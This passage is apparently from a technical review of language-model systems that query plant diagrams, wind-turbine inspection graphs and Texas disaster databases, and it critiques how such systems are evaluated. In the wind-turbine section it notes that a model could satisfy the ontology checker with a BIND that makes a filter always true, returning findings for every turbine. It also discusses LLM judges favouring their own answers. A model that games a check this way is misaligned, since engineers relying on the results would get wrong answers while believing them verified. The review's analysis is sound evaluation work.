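| Knowledge inference (3) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
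| Summary (1) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| All 19 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Average of commercial models | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The four methods score almost the same on questions that look up a single fact. The whole graph's lead over the Cypher query comes from the other questions, and over a third of it comes from the three inference questions, which ask the model to go beyond the diagram. The lead is also small, at 0.05 over 38 answers per method, and the authors give no margin of error.

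The path-tracing tool did worse on path questions than either the whole graph or the Cypher query. Vector search is again weak on lists, because it can miss some of the eleven valves. Giving the model the whole graph also helps in safety work. If the graph contains no relief valve for an exchanger, the model can conclude that the diagram shows none, provided the condensing step kept all the valves. If the model receives only a few retrieved nodes, the valve may be missing because it ranked too low.

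The Cypher route depends most on the model. Its scores ranged from 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.86 for GPT-5-mini, and only the two GPT-5 models scored above 0.75. With the whole graph, no commercial model scored below 0.78. Unlike the commercial models, small models running on a desktop computer did better with vector search than with the whole graph. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.72 with vector search and 0.30 with the whole graph. The tests date from September 2025, and a current model would probably write better queries.

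### Wrong queries that still run

Cypher did worse partly because the test gave each model only one attempt at each query. Alimin and Schweidtmann report frequent query errors, which they attribute to the fact that the model had the schema but no information about how the nodes actually connect. They expect retries to help. *CypherGuard* (2026), for example, rewrites a query that raises an error or returns no rows, but it would not rewrite a wrong query that returns some rows.

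The paper presents the Cypher route as the safer design because the database rejects "malformed or hallucinated syntax" instead of returning incorrect data. The database does reject a query with a missing bracket, but it still runs one with an invented name, because Neo4j's *List of notification codes* classes an unknown label, relationship type or property as a warning. A search for nodes labelled `Perso` instead of `Person` finds nothing, and a similar slip in a plant query could make it look as if the plant had no safety valves.

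A query that uses valid names but has the wrong meaning produces no warning. If the model reverses the arrow in the query above, the database returns the butterfly valve on the tank's outlet instead of the valves on its inlets. A crew trying to isolate the tank from upstream equipment would then close the wrong valve.

Such errors can be very common in weaker models. In *PIPE-Cypher*, Ranganath and Raghavendra (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 296 questions about financial and social-network graphs. About 96% of its queries had valid syntax and 92% fitted the schema, but only 19% returned the right answer. On plant diagrams, *PIDQA* (2025) used the much older GPT-3.5 to query 500 synthetic drawings. Even with a detailed schema, 46% of its queries about connections between components were wrong. These questions resemble real safety checks, such as whether an automatic valve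 sits between an oil tank and a manual valve. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed most of the remaining errors.

### The safety valve and the similarity score

The study also scored every answer by its semantic similarity to the reference answer. This can go wrong, for example in a lookup of the set pressure of SV 104.01, where the reference answer is "6.0 bar".

| Model | What it received | Its answer | Semantic similarity | Judge's correctness mark |
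|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Condensed graph | "6.0 bar" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Condensed graph | The right figure, with correct details | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Image of the diagram | A wrong figure, in similar detail | About the same as Opus | 0.2 |

Haiku's error came from misreading the picture, so it is not evidence against retrieval from the graph. But its wrong answer scores about as high on similarity as Opus's correct, detailed one, so no sensible cut-off would accept Opus's answer and reject Haiku's. Both answers score lower because they are longer than the reference, and the one number that matters barely affects the score.

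Other research finds the same weakness. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number (a 20% stake and a 5% stake). The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, which the forest fire system used for search, scored between 49% and 52.5% in every number format. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, similarity between numbers depended more on how they were written than on their size. On such a measure, "6.0 bar" could be closer to "60 bar" than to "5.8 bar".

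An evaluation that relies on similarity can therefore show that an answer is on the right topic, but not that a reading, threshold or date is correct. The same limit applies to any hazard system whose developers report high similarity to reference answers as accuracy. A simple alternative for lookups is to extract the value and unit from the answer and compare them with the record. All eight single-fact questions have short, exact reference answers, so a short program could have marked most of them. The program would need rules for converting units, since 600 kPa and 6 bar are the same pressure.

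### The judge was one of the tested models

Alimin and Schweidtmann chose the model judge as their main measure because it caught errors like Haiku's wrong pressure. But their composite score hides much of what the judge caught. Haiku's answer got 0.2 for correctness and 0.6 for relatedness. These marks suggest that the rescaling divides by five, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score. The authors describe a wrong pressure as still "partially complete, and coherent". If completeness earned 0.6 and coherence 1.0, the dangerous answer would score 0.6 overall.

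If every right answer scored 1.0 and every wrong one 0.6, Cypher's 0.88 on single facts would mean that 30% of those answers were wrong. The true share may well be lower, because correct answers can also lose marks, for example for being incomplete. Readers can't tell how many answers were wrong, because the tables comparing the tools give only the composite score. Correctness should be scored separately, because an operator who looks up a set pressure needs the right value.

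Model judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), seven of eight judges favoured their own answers to medical questions when ranking answers on overall quality. Judges ranked answers from their own model family higher than outside judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even with criteria that a program could check. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

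GPT-5-mini was both the judge and one of the best-scoring models. This casts some doubt on comparisons between models, such as its 0.86 with Cypher against 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4. Comparisons between retrieval methods within GPT-5-mini's own results are less affected, since any bias would probably raise all four scores. A preference for OpenAI's models can't explain all the differences between models, because GPT-4o scored only 0.60 with Cypher.

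*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may give its own answers high marks because they are good, and that only an independent standard can separate quality from bias. The authors had no human marks for their answers and instead checked the judge against semantic similarity, which they had just found unreliable. They estimate that marking everything by hand would take 250 hours at a minute per mark, but at that rate a person could check a sample of 200 in under four hours.

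Short reference answers can also lead to grading errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model's judgments of Korean legal answers matched people's 88% of the time. Its errors included marking down answers that were more detailed than a short reference and accepting generic answers that lacked a necessary name.

The judge's scores are also only as reliable as the reference answers. One question asks which valves to close to isolate tank T4750 from all upstream equipment. The reference answer lists two, on the feed line and the return line. The line from safety valve SV 104.01 also leads into the tank. A crew can't simply shut that valve, but it would need to know about the line. An answer that mentioned the line would be better than the reference answer, but could lose marks for the difference.

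### Questions that go beyond the diagram

One of the three knowledge inference questions asks what would happen if the heating fluid in exchanger H1007 rose from its design temperature to 120 °C. The reference answer mixes several kinds of statement:

| Statement in the reference answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The exchanger's design limit is 100 °C | The diagram |
| 120 °C exceeds it by 20 °C | Subtraction |
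| Heat transfer would rise, perhaps beyond the design figure of 313 kW | A recorded figure and general physics |
| Thermal stress could damage the equipment | Engineering knowledge |
| The tank's temperature control would have to compensate | A prediction based on how the parts connect |

The diagram alone supports only the first two rows. The rest would be overreach if the engineer had asked for the design limit, but the engineer asked for a prediction, and refusing to make one would be unhelpful. However, the overall score averages such questions with lookups, where the model should add nothing. In use, the system could at least mark which statements come from the diagram, so that an engineer knows which to check against the drawing and which to question on engineering grounds.

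Another inference question asks for safety recommendations, and the 2025 paper shows that these may depend little on the diagram. Alimin and colleagues counted recommendations that mentioned specific parts of the plant separately from those that would suit any plant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave six of each from the condensed graph. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, could neither describe the process nor list a single valve, but it still gave four generic recommendations, which must have come almost entirely from its training.

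Specific advice is not necessarily better grounded. Sonnet recommended more pressure safety valves, including at the discharge of pump P4712, which SV 104.01 already protects according to the process summary in the 2026 reference answers. However, the reference answer on safety describes the same valve as failing to protect the tank, whose design limits are 0.1 bar and below, and describes pressure relief for the pumps as missing or unclear. Because that answer overlooks the valve's role at the pump, a model that correctly identifies this role could lose marks.

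### From one page to a whole plant

All these results come from one simple page, whereas real diagrams are denser and a plant has many of them. Putting the whole graph into every prompt costs more as the diagram grows. Even on this page, it cost about 0.4 cents per question with GPT-5-mini, against 0.16 cents for the Cypher route. Alimin and Schweidtmann expect the more selective tools to become more important as diagrams grow, even though the whole graph did best in their test. Neo4j's *What Connects to This Pump?* (2026), a listing for a November conference, describes one such tool, an agent at the engineering firm JGC that writes its own Cypher queries over plant diagrams.

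The test also started from a machine-readable file, while most industrial diagrams are still PDFs or paper. Those have to be converted into graphs first, and *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) notes that language models used for this without constraints have produced inconsistent or physically impossible readings. For *PIDQA*, people checked and corrected the graphs before any questions were asked. Without that step, a correct query could return the wrong valve, and the answer would still match the retrieved data.

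## Wind turbine inspections: checking the query before it runs

In the plant diagram test, each model had one attempt at writing a Cypher query, and nothing checked the query's meaning before the database ran it. Verstraeten, Chesterman and colleagues (2026) include such a check in their system for answering engineers' questions about gearbox inspections, described in *Ontology-Grounded Large Language Models for Reliable Querying of Wind Turbine Inspection Knowledge*. Many wind turbines are offshore, where repairs need special vessels and good weather, so overlooking a severe finding can be expensive.

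### From a report to a graph

Software converts the PDF inspection reports to text with tables, and a parser extracts each report's details and findings. Each finding has a severity, a type, a description, a picture reference, a gearbox stage and a component. A generator then writes the findings as triples and links each one to its source report. People wrote only the core schema and the list of fault types.

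The system validates these records with SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a W3C standard for testing whether RDF data has a required form. A SHACL "shape" lists what a record must contain. A shape for findings might look like this:

```
wt:FindingShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass wt:Finding ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path wt:severity ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:in ( wt:Minor wt:Moderate wt:Severe )
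  ] .
```

Verstraeten and colleagues require every finding to have an identity, a place in the gearbox and at least one severity from a fixed list of three. They are less strict about other fields.

SHACL would catch a finding whose severity the parser lost, but not a severe finding recorded as minor, because both values are allowed. It would also miss a table row that the parser skipped, because a finding that isn't in the graph can't break a rule. The authors don't report how accurately the parser reads the reports, and even a perfect query can't retrieve missing data. Wei and colleagues traced half of the errors they verified in a text-to-SPARQL system to facts missing from the graph. The parser also extracts only the report details and tables, so an engineer still has to open the PDF to read the inspector's written conclusions and recommendations.

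### How the model writes a query

The language model is CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model from 2023. It runs locally, which keeps the inspection data confidential. It is weak by 2026 standards, so the system gives it a lot of help.

The language model's main help is a collection of 106 example questions, each paired with a SPARQL query. For every new question, the system retrieves the most similar examples using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same embedding model as in the forest fire system. The search in that system determined which facts the model received, but here it only selects examples, so its weakness with numbers and names matters much less. For instance, questions about turbines WTA01 and WTG07 need the same query pattern, so the search doesn't have to tell them apart.

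The prompt starts with fixed rules for writing SPARQL, followed by the retrieved examples, the question and the schema. It can end with a list of gearbox stages and components with their official abbreviations. The schema groups relations by the class they describe and shows what kind of value each relation takes.

Ordinary code then repairs common errors in the model's query, such as a missing prefix, a malformed count or a filter on an undefined variable. Writing and running a query takes about 15 seconds on average.

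### Checking a query against the ontology

The ontology-based query checker compares the query with the schema and doesn't look at the data. Suppose an engineer asks which turbines have severe damage, and the model writes this query (an invented example in the paper's vocabulary):

```
SELECT ?turbine
WHERE {
  ?turbine a wt:WindTurbine .
  ?turbine wt:severity wt:Severe .
}
```

1. The checker parses the query to make sure that its syntax is valid.
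2. It extracts the triple patterns, of which this query has two.
3. It looks up the domain and range of each relation. The domain is the class that the relation's subjects must belong to, and the range is the class or data type of its values. In this ontology, the domain of `severity` is `Finding`. The first pattern makes `?turbine` a wind turbine, so the second pattern breaks the domain rule.
4. The system sends the error to the model, along with the question, the schema, the faulty query and up to three examples, and asks for a correction.
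5. The checker tests the new query. If the model still hasn't produced a valid query after a set number of attempts, the system returns "unknown" and runs nothing.

A correct repair looks for findings instead and gets the turbine from each one:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?turbineId
WHERE {
  ?finding a wt:Finding .
  ?finding wt:severity wt:Severe .
  ?finding wt:turbineId ?turbineId .
}
```

Without the check, the database would have run the first query and returned nothing, because it records no severity for the turbines themselves. An engineer could easily have mistaken the empty result for good news.

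The checker has to apply domain rules more strictly than a reasoner does. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, explain that reasoners use domain rules in OWL, W3C's language for ontologies, to infer facts. If the data stated that a turbine has a severity, a reasoner would infer that the turbine is also a finding. It would report an inconsistency only if the ontology declared that nothing can be both.

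Other rules require that every relation exists in the ontology, that consecutive patterns fit together and that the query defines every variable it uses. Verstraeten and colleagues print only one repair, to a query that broke the last rule. The question was about findings on turbines WTA01, WTG07 and WTD05, but the query filtered on a variable, `?aboutTurbine`, that appeared nowhere else. SPARQL drops any row for which it can't evaluate the filter, so this query would also have returned nothing, as if the three turbines had no findings. The model fixed it by linking each finding to its turbine. The new query still doesn't return the turbine's name, so the engineer might not be able to tell which turbine has which fault.

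The model could also have used the error message in this example to get around the checker. According to the message, a variable can get its value from a triple pattern or from `BIND`, a command that sets a value within the query. If the model had added `BIND("WTA01" AS ?aboutTurbine)`, the filter would always be true. The query would then return the findings for all fifteen turbines in the graph, and none of the rules in the paper would prevent this.

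Commands like `BIND` are another exception to the rule that a query returns only stored or derived facts, because they can put text from the query itself into the result. In *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, Fitch (2026) found that 122 of the 1,000 reference queries in a public benchmark returned only a value from the question.

### How the system performed

The checker comes from work by Allemang and Sequeda in 2024. In their earlier test on business data, a language model writing SPARQL answered 54% of questions correctly. Adding the checker and repairs raised this to 72%. The system answered "I don't know" to another 8% and got 20% wrong.

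Verstraeten and colleagues tested their version on 50 questions that were not among the examples, each with a handwritten reference query. Of the model's queries, 48 ran without an error, which is the 96% in the paper's abstract. The checker flagged five queries, and the model repaired three of them. The other two are probably the ones that didn't run. They don't report a run without the checker, so its benefit is unknown, but it can't have helped with more than three of the 50 answers. They also don't test the system without the examples or with another model.

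F1 and exact match both measure whether the answers were correct. F1 is the F-measure from the forest fire tests, applied here to the rows of the result. Exact match requires the whole result to be identical to the reference.

| Difficulty | Questions | Mean F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Medium | 29 | 0.90 | 24% |
| Complex | 15 | 0.89 | 33% |
| All, as reported | 50 | 0.94 | 38% |

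The first three rows don't average to the last one. Weighted by the number of questions, they give an F1 of 0.91 and an exact match rate of 32%, so the overall figures may come from a different run.

The gap between the F1 of 0.94 and the exact match rate of 38% is more puzzling. The paper attributes it to minor discrepancies, such as extra or missing values in otherwise correct rows. Many of these may well be harmless. But the scoring is lenient, because it pairs each row with the reference row it overlaps most, and in one of the paper's own examples a wrong row gets full credit.

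### A query that ran and gave the wrong answer

The question in that example was how many findings each turbine has. With shorter variable names, the model's query was:

```
SELECT ?turbine (COUNT(?f) AS ?n)
WHERE {
  ?f a wt:Finding ;
     wt:turbineId ?turbine .
}
```

The query is missing its last line, `GROUP BY ?turbine`. Without it, the database counted all the findings together and returned one row instead of fifteen. The query passed the checker because its classes and relations are correct.

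The paper gives this answer a precision of 1.0, so its one row was counted as correct. But all fifteen turbines have findings, so the total must be higher than the count for any single turbine. An answer can therefore have a high F1 and still contain wrong figures. The paper reports six answers with an F1 below 1, so the share of fully correct answers from this system, which is meant to inform repairs, could be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

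A stricter database would have rejected this query, because the SPARQL standard doesn't allow a query to return `?turbine` next to a count without grouping by it. But most errors of meaning don't break the standard's rules. If an engineer asks for the latest inspection and the model uses `MIN` where it needs `MAX`, the query is still valid, and the database returns the date of the earliest one.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested how many errors ontology checks catch. Seven language models wrote and ran SPARQL queries to answer 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins, with three attempts at each. A check based on UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, so a flag barely helped to distinguish them. The researchers also planted faults in correct queries. In 245 cases they changed only the query's meaning, for example by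 swapping `MIN` and `MAX` or dropping a grouping key, and the check caught none of them.

A much simpler method, asking for a new query whenever the result was empty, caught 79% of all the planted faults without any false alarms, while the ontology check caught 60%. But the simpler method caught only 2.5% of the models' real errors, because nearly all of their wrong answers contained plausible rows. It would also raise more false alarms in hazard monitoring, where "no severe findings" is often the right answer.

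The wind turbine checker probably does better than the one for UniProt. Many of the UniProt checker's false alarms came from terms that the data used but the ontology didn't declare. Verstraeten and colleagues generate their data from their own schema, so such mismatches should be rare. The models in the UniProt test also received their query results and could fix obvious failures before answering, whereas CodeLlama writes its query without receiving any results, which leaves more basic errors for a checker to catch. Neither difference helps a checker catch changes of meaning, since a query can satisfy every rule in the ontology and still answer a different question from the one asked.

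Catching those errors requires comparing the query with the question. Orzechowski and colleagues gave both to a model judge, which caught all 41 meaning changes it was given. On the models' real answers, however, retries triggered by the judge's flags fixed 40 wrong answers but spoiled 83 correct ones, while retries after the ontology check fixed 28 and spoiled five. A judge's flag may therefore be more useful as a warning to the engineer than as an instruction to the model.

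### How well newer models write queries

Models much stronger than CodeLlama also write many queries that are valid but wrong. *Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (Lyu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89–99% of the Cypher queries written by six large models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had valid syntax, but only 48–58% returned the right result. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

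Lyu and colleagues use "execution accuracy" to mean the share of queries that return the right result, while *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to mean the share that run without an error. For these models the two measures differ by about 40 percentage points, so anyone comparing systems needs to know which one a developer means.

The wording of the question matters at least as much as the model. Lyu and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max answer differently worded questions in GQL, a newer graph query language. When the questions explicitly described the graph pattern to look for, 72–93% of the results were right, depending on the subject area. Other questions used the language of a business analyst, much as an engineer does when asking "which gearboxes should worry us?" For these, 4–10% of the results were right, and explaining the unstated assumptions raised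 this only to 20–36%.

Orzechowski and colleagues found a similar drop. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 95.6% of the questions about UniProt that the researchers generated, but only 11.8% of 170 questions written by people. The researchers had excluded or clarified ambiguous questions in their generated set, so unclear questions may explain part of the drop. Strict marking may also contribute.

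Language models write correct queries much more often when the ontology uses clear names. Fitch gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, a complete ontology and 1,000 questions about computer science publications. With the database's own vocabulary, 56% of the query results matched the reference exactly. With clearer names, which software translated back before running the query, 81% did. Fitch had rewritten the questions to remove ambiguity, so the match rate would probably be lower for engineers' own questions. Still, the result supports Verstraeten and colleagues' decision to design their ontology with language models in mind.

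A newer local model could also help while keeping inspection data in-house. In *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, Fitch and Kurtz (2026) tested several sizes of model on 21 questions about brain imaging records. Accuracy was 24% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 38% with 14 billion and 100% with 27 billion. CodeLlama-13B is close in size to the 14-billion-parameter model, so much of its performance probably comes from the examples in the prompt.

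Without a supplied ontology, models have to explore the graph themselves. Wisam and Li (2026), in *KGVoyager*, built an agent that does this by searching for classes and relations and testing draft queries. Its F1 averaged 64.6% across four specialist graphs and four models, and GPT-6 Sol reached 85.4% on a graph about carbon in soil. Some of the agent's failures were also not visible from the outside, and Wisam and Li warn users to verify results that inform decisions.

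Developers have had more success preventing invented identifiers. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, measured an 81% rate of invented identifiers when GPT-4o wrote queries for Wikidata directly. When the model wrote names and descriptions instead and software looked up the identifiers, the rate fell to almost zero. Only 51% of the resulting queries matched the reference query. Many of the others had the wrong structure or used real identifiers for the wrong items.

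### What the engineer can rely on

In Verstraeten and colleagues' design, every entry in the result table comes from the graph or from a calculation on it, except for values written into the query itself. The model cannot add a prediction for the next 48 hours or a recommendation to send drones, as the forest fire system did. Each finding links to its report, so an engineer can check a surprising severity against the original and perhaps find a parsing error.

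The engineer has less protection against a misread question, because the table looks equally reliable whichever question it answers. The system could show the query next to the result, ideally with a plain-language description that software generates from the query itself. A description such as "Counts all findings, not grouped by turbine" would have exposed the missing line. Simple checks on the result also help. For example, an answer about "each turbine" should have fifteen rows.

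As in the mine, a model that turned the table into sentences could still add claims that aren't in the table. For example, it could write that a bearing with a severe finding "will soon fail". The query checker would not catch this, because it runs before the model writes the sentence.

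## Disaster data for Texas: saying when the data is missing

*DisasterLex* (Xiao, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant for emergency analysts in Texas, who have to combine data on hazards, residents and facilities. Before the system writes a query, it looks up known gaps in the data and passes a warning to the model that writes the answer. The wind turbine system's query checker can't warn an engineer about missing data.

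The database divides Texas into 827,648 hexagonal cells of about 0.74 square kilometres each. Its 36 tables, linked by a shared cell number, cover subjects such as flood risk, population and the number of hospitals in each cell. Another table links each cell to its county.

### From a flood question to SQL

An analyst who asks about hospitals in flood-exposed zones can't be expected to know that the data is in tables named `EX_LIFE_004` and `HP_FLD_002`. A knowledge graph curated by experts connects the terms in the question to those tables. It has 107 concepts, each with a list of synonyms, and 52 links from concepts to tables. Another 117 links record causes and effects, such as "impervious surfaces increase runoff".

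Ordinary code searches the question for the synonyms and follows the links. For "How many hospitals in a given county are in flood-exposed zones?" it finds the two tables and adds the county table, so the model receives 12 columns instead of all 150. The code always picks the same tables for the same words, but it can't match a word that isn't on any list.

Xiao and colleagues trace a longer question of this kind through the whole system, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the language model. The user reports flooding in Hidalgo County and asks which hospitals are at risk and where patients may be stranded.

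1. The model extracts the place, the hazard and a "criticality" from 1 to 5. This question gets a 4, the level for an event already under way. The data check also runs at this stage.
2. The model assigns the question to one of three operational categories and selects one of 18 prompt templates, in this case the one for medical triage.
3. A planning agent, a model that can call tools, looks up causal links. It finds a chain from flooding through blocked roads, isolated staff and supplies, and exhausted backup power to hospital failure. It then lists the figures to retrieve.
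4. A second agent writes the SQL, runs it and writes the answer. It uses the tables on flood risk, hospitals, community resilience and counties.

The paper describes the SQL without printing it. With simplified names, the part about hospitals might look like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM hospitals
JOIN flood    USING (hex_id)
JOIN counties USING (hex_id)
WHERE county = 'Hidalgo County'
  AND hospital_count > 0
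  AND flood_score >= 75
```

Each `JOIN` matches rows that describe the same cell. The system reported 12 cells with hospitals, of which six had a high flood risk.

These figures come from the data, but they are easy to misread. They count cells, and one cell can contain several hospitals. The flood score comes from the National Risk Index, a federal rating of long-term risk, so it doesn't show which areas are flooded now. The only evidence that Hidalgo County is flooding is the user's statement.

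### How −999 becomes a plausible average

Some fields in the database contain −999 where a value is missing. CDC, the US public health agency, uses this placeholder in its Social Vulnerability Index, one of the sources for the Texas tables. The index combines factors such as poverty, crowded housing and lack of a car. CU Anschutz's *Social Vulnerability Index (SVI)* explains that the index's ranks run from 0 (least vulnerable) to 1 (most vulnerable). CDC excludes −999 from further calculations, but a database treats it as an ordinary number unless the query excludes it.

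Suppose a county has 5,000 cells. In 4,999 of them the rank is 0.60, and in the last one it is missing. A plain average gives:

(4,999 × 0.60 − 999) / 5,000 = 0.40

The right answer is 0.60, but 0.40 looks like a normal rank, and it makes a county with above-average vulnerability look safer than most. A second missing value would lower the average to 0.20. In a county of ten cells, the same mistake would give −99.4, which anyone would notice. Comparing the answer with the query result would not catch the error, because the database did return 0.40.

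The condition `WHERE sovi <> -999` corrects the average by excluding cells with missing data. The answer should also state how many cells had a value, since an average over half a county may not describe the other half.

Placeholders also distort filter results. If a hospital's cell had a flood score of −999, the query above would leave the hospital out of the at-risk count because −999 fails the condition `flood_score >= 75`. An analyst could then assume the hospital had a low score when its score was missing.

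A rank of −999 can also mean that a census tract has no residents, rather than that its data is missing, according to CDC's documentation for the 2016 index. A rule needs to check the population field as well as the rank to tell the two cases apart.

Even people who write reference queries make this mistake. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) includes a benchmark query in which missing heights and weights corrupted the highest and lowest body mass index. Xiao and colleagues also compute their numeric reference answers with SQL. If one of those queries included a placeholder for missing data in an average, a system that handled the missing data correctly would lose marks.

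### Rules for known gaps

The data check uses rules that people wrote in advance. One list contains known placeholders, such as −999 in the vulnerability field, and another contains blocked tables. If the concepts in a question lead to an affected table, the software writes a disclosure and passes it to the later stages. A separate validator rejects any SQL that refers to a blocked table.

A better language model could not replace this check, because the database does the averaging and the model may receive only the result. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) shows a similar problem with four Claude models that ordered stock using undated prices, some of which were out of date. In the main test, the outdated prices led to a wrong order 60% of the time with the cheapest model and 62% with the most expensive, and none of the models flagged a problem.

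In Besanson's test, a program with access to the dates caught every outdated price but none of the changed units or plausible but wrong values, because it had no rules for them. The Texas check would also miss errors it has no rules for, such as a new placeholder like −1, or a −499 created by averaging the placeholder for a missing value with a neighbour's value when converting the data to hexagons.

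A rule that looks for placeholders would also fail to detect a missing value that someone had replaced with a plausible one. In the Chicago crime database that *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes, the developers replaced missing dates with the most frequent date in the same year, so counts by date include records whose true dates are unknown.

Models often overlook placeholders even when they are in the input. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tables containing values such as −1 and 9999, with a prompt telling them to watch for bad data. With code tools, o4-mini answered every question correctly when the tables were clean, but only 55% when they contained these values. Newer models may well do better.

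A general warning can also stop models from answering valid questions. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed database questions. With a plain prompt, the models recognised 32% of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 49%. When the prompt mentioned that the question might contain errors, the average rose to 67%, although it was only 59% for questions that needed missing tables or columns. A prompt that asserted an error raised the average to 93%, but the models then wrote SQL for only 52% of the valid questions. A disclosure that names the affected field avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to infer what is wrong.

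The model that writes the answer could leave out the disclosure, and the analyst would not see it. The software could prevent this by printing the disclosure next to the answer.

Other systems look elsewhere for missing data. *Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports* (Kuai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether it has enough evidence and searches online if it doesn't. This suits questions about past disasters, but during a flood an analyst would need to know which figures came from the county's data and which from a web page.

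### How the system scored

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on 75 questions, with seven language models and three runs for each. They divided the questions into four tiers. Seventeen test whether the system selects the right category, 19 test its use of causal links, 26 require data from several tables, and 13 test whether it discloses missing data.

Each answer gets up to 5 points, nearly all from fixed rules. A model judge awards at most one point, and only on five questions. However, the rules are applied to claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts from each answer. When one author checked 247 extracted claims, 97% of the numeric claims were right, but only 85% of the yes-or-no claims were, and the disclosure tier relies on the yes-or-no claims.

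This is still better than the scoring in the same group's earlier benchmark, *FloodSQL-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which has 443 questions about flood data in three states. To avoid running slow map queries, the group scored each model's SQL by its semantic similarity to the reference SQL. Omitting `<> -999` from a query would hardly change that score. Several of the sample questions also specify "non-null" values, a reminder about gaps that few analysts would include.

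The Texas system's average ranged from 1.65 with Llama 3.3 70B to 3.56 with Qwen 3.6 Flash. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. LightRAG retrieves text using a graph it builds from documents, while ReFoRCE and CHESS are text-to-SQL systems. The plain agent is a simplified version of the Texas system, with the same database and graph tools but no categories, templates or separate planning stage.

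| System | Multi-table questions | Disclosure | All 75 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisasterLex | 2.95 | 4.45 | 3.54 |
| Plain agent | 1.81 | 3.51 | 2.40 |
| LightRAG | 0.39 | 2.89 | 1.29 |
| ReFoRCE | 0.46 | 1.77 | 0.62 |
| CHESS | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The authors conclude that their system beats the outside systems by a factor of 1.4 to 2.75, depending on the model. But a note under their results lists "no routing / EKG / DB access" for those systems (EKG is the expert graph). A system can't count hospital cells in a database it can't access, so the low multi-table scores are unsurprising. The paper doesn't explain how the two text-to-SQL systems were supposed to work without a database.

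The tests also favour the system in other ways. The first tier checks whether an answer falls into the system's own categories, which the outside systems don't use. The causal tier checks for concepts from the system's graph, and the system's prompt tells the model to name them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this measures use of the graph, not whether the causes are correct. These two tiers make up almost half the questions.

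The authors also wrote the questions themselves while looking at the list of tables and concepts. They finalized the test set before running any system on it and adjusted their prompts on a separate set, which guards against tuning the system to the test. But the questions may still match the graph's vocabulary better than questions from someone who hadn't seen the list.

The disclosure scores need careful interpretation. One question asks for social vulnerability "including those with missing SoVI data", so the model can learn of the gap from the question. The paper doesn't report how often the system warns of missing data when the data is complete, so a system that warns often might score well. LightRAG, which had no database, scored 3.74 on disclosure with Qwen3 8B, close to DisasterLex's 3.92. The paper also includes no test of DisasterLex with only the data check removed, so the check's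 contribution is unknown.

### Whether the expert graph helped

It is fairer to compare the full system with the plain agent, because both can query the database. The full system was better at saying when data was missing with six of the seven models, although 13 questions are too few for the small differences to mean much. The next table gives the scores on multi-table questions. Its last column shows the scores when the system searches the graph's source documents instead of using the graph.

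| Model | Full system | Plain agent with graph | Plain agent with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.95 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 2.96 | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.47 |

Xiao and colleagues compare the last column with the first. Replacing the graph with text lowers the score by more than a point for Gemini and Qwen 3.6, by half a point for DeepSeek, and by 0.04 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen3 models. Llama 3.3 70B scores slightly higher with text. The researchers suggest that only the more capable models can take advantage of the graph.

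But the text version also lacks the categories, templates and planning stage. Only the comparison between the last two columns isolates the graph's effect. The difference there is 0.02 for Gemini and reaches 0.4 only for Qwen3 8B. The graph may help more when combined with the other stages, but the paper doesn't include a test of this.

Only two models score clearly higher on multi-table questions with the full system than with the plain agent, and part of that lead may come from the scoring. In the Hidalgo County question, one of the five points is for selecting the expected category. If the other multi-table questions are scored the same way and the plain agent can't earn that point, the point would account for most of the full system's 1.14-point lead when both run on Gemini.

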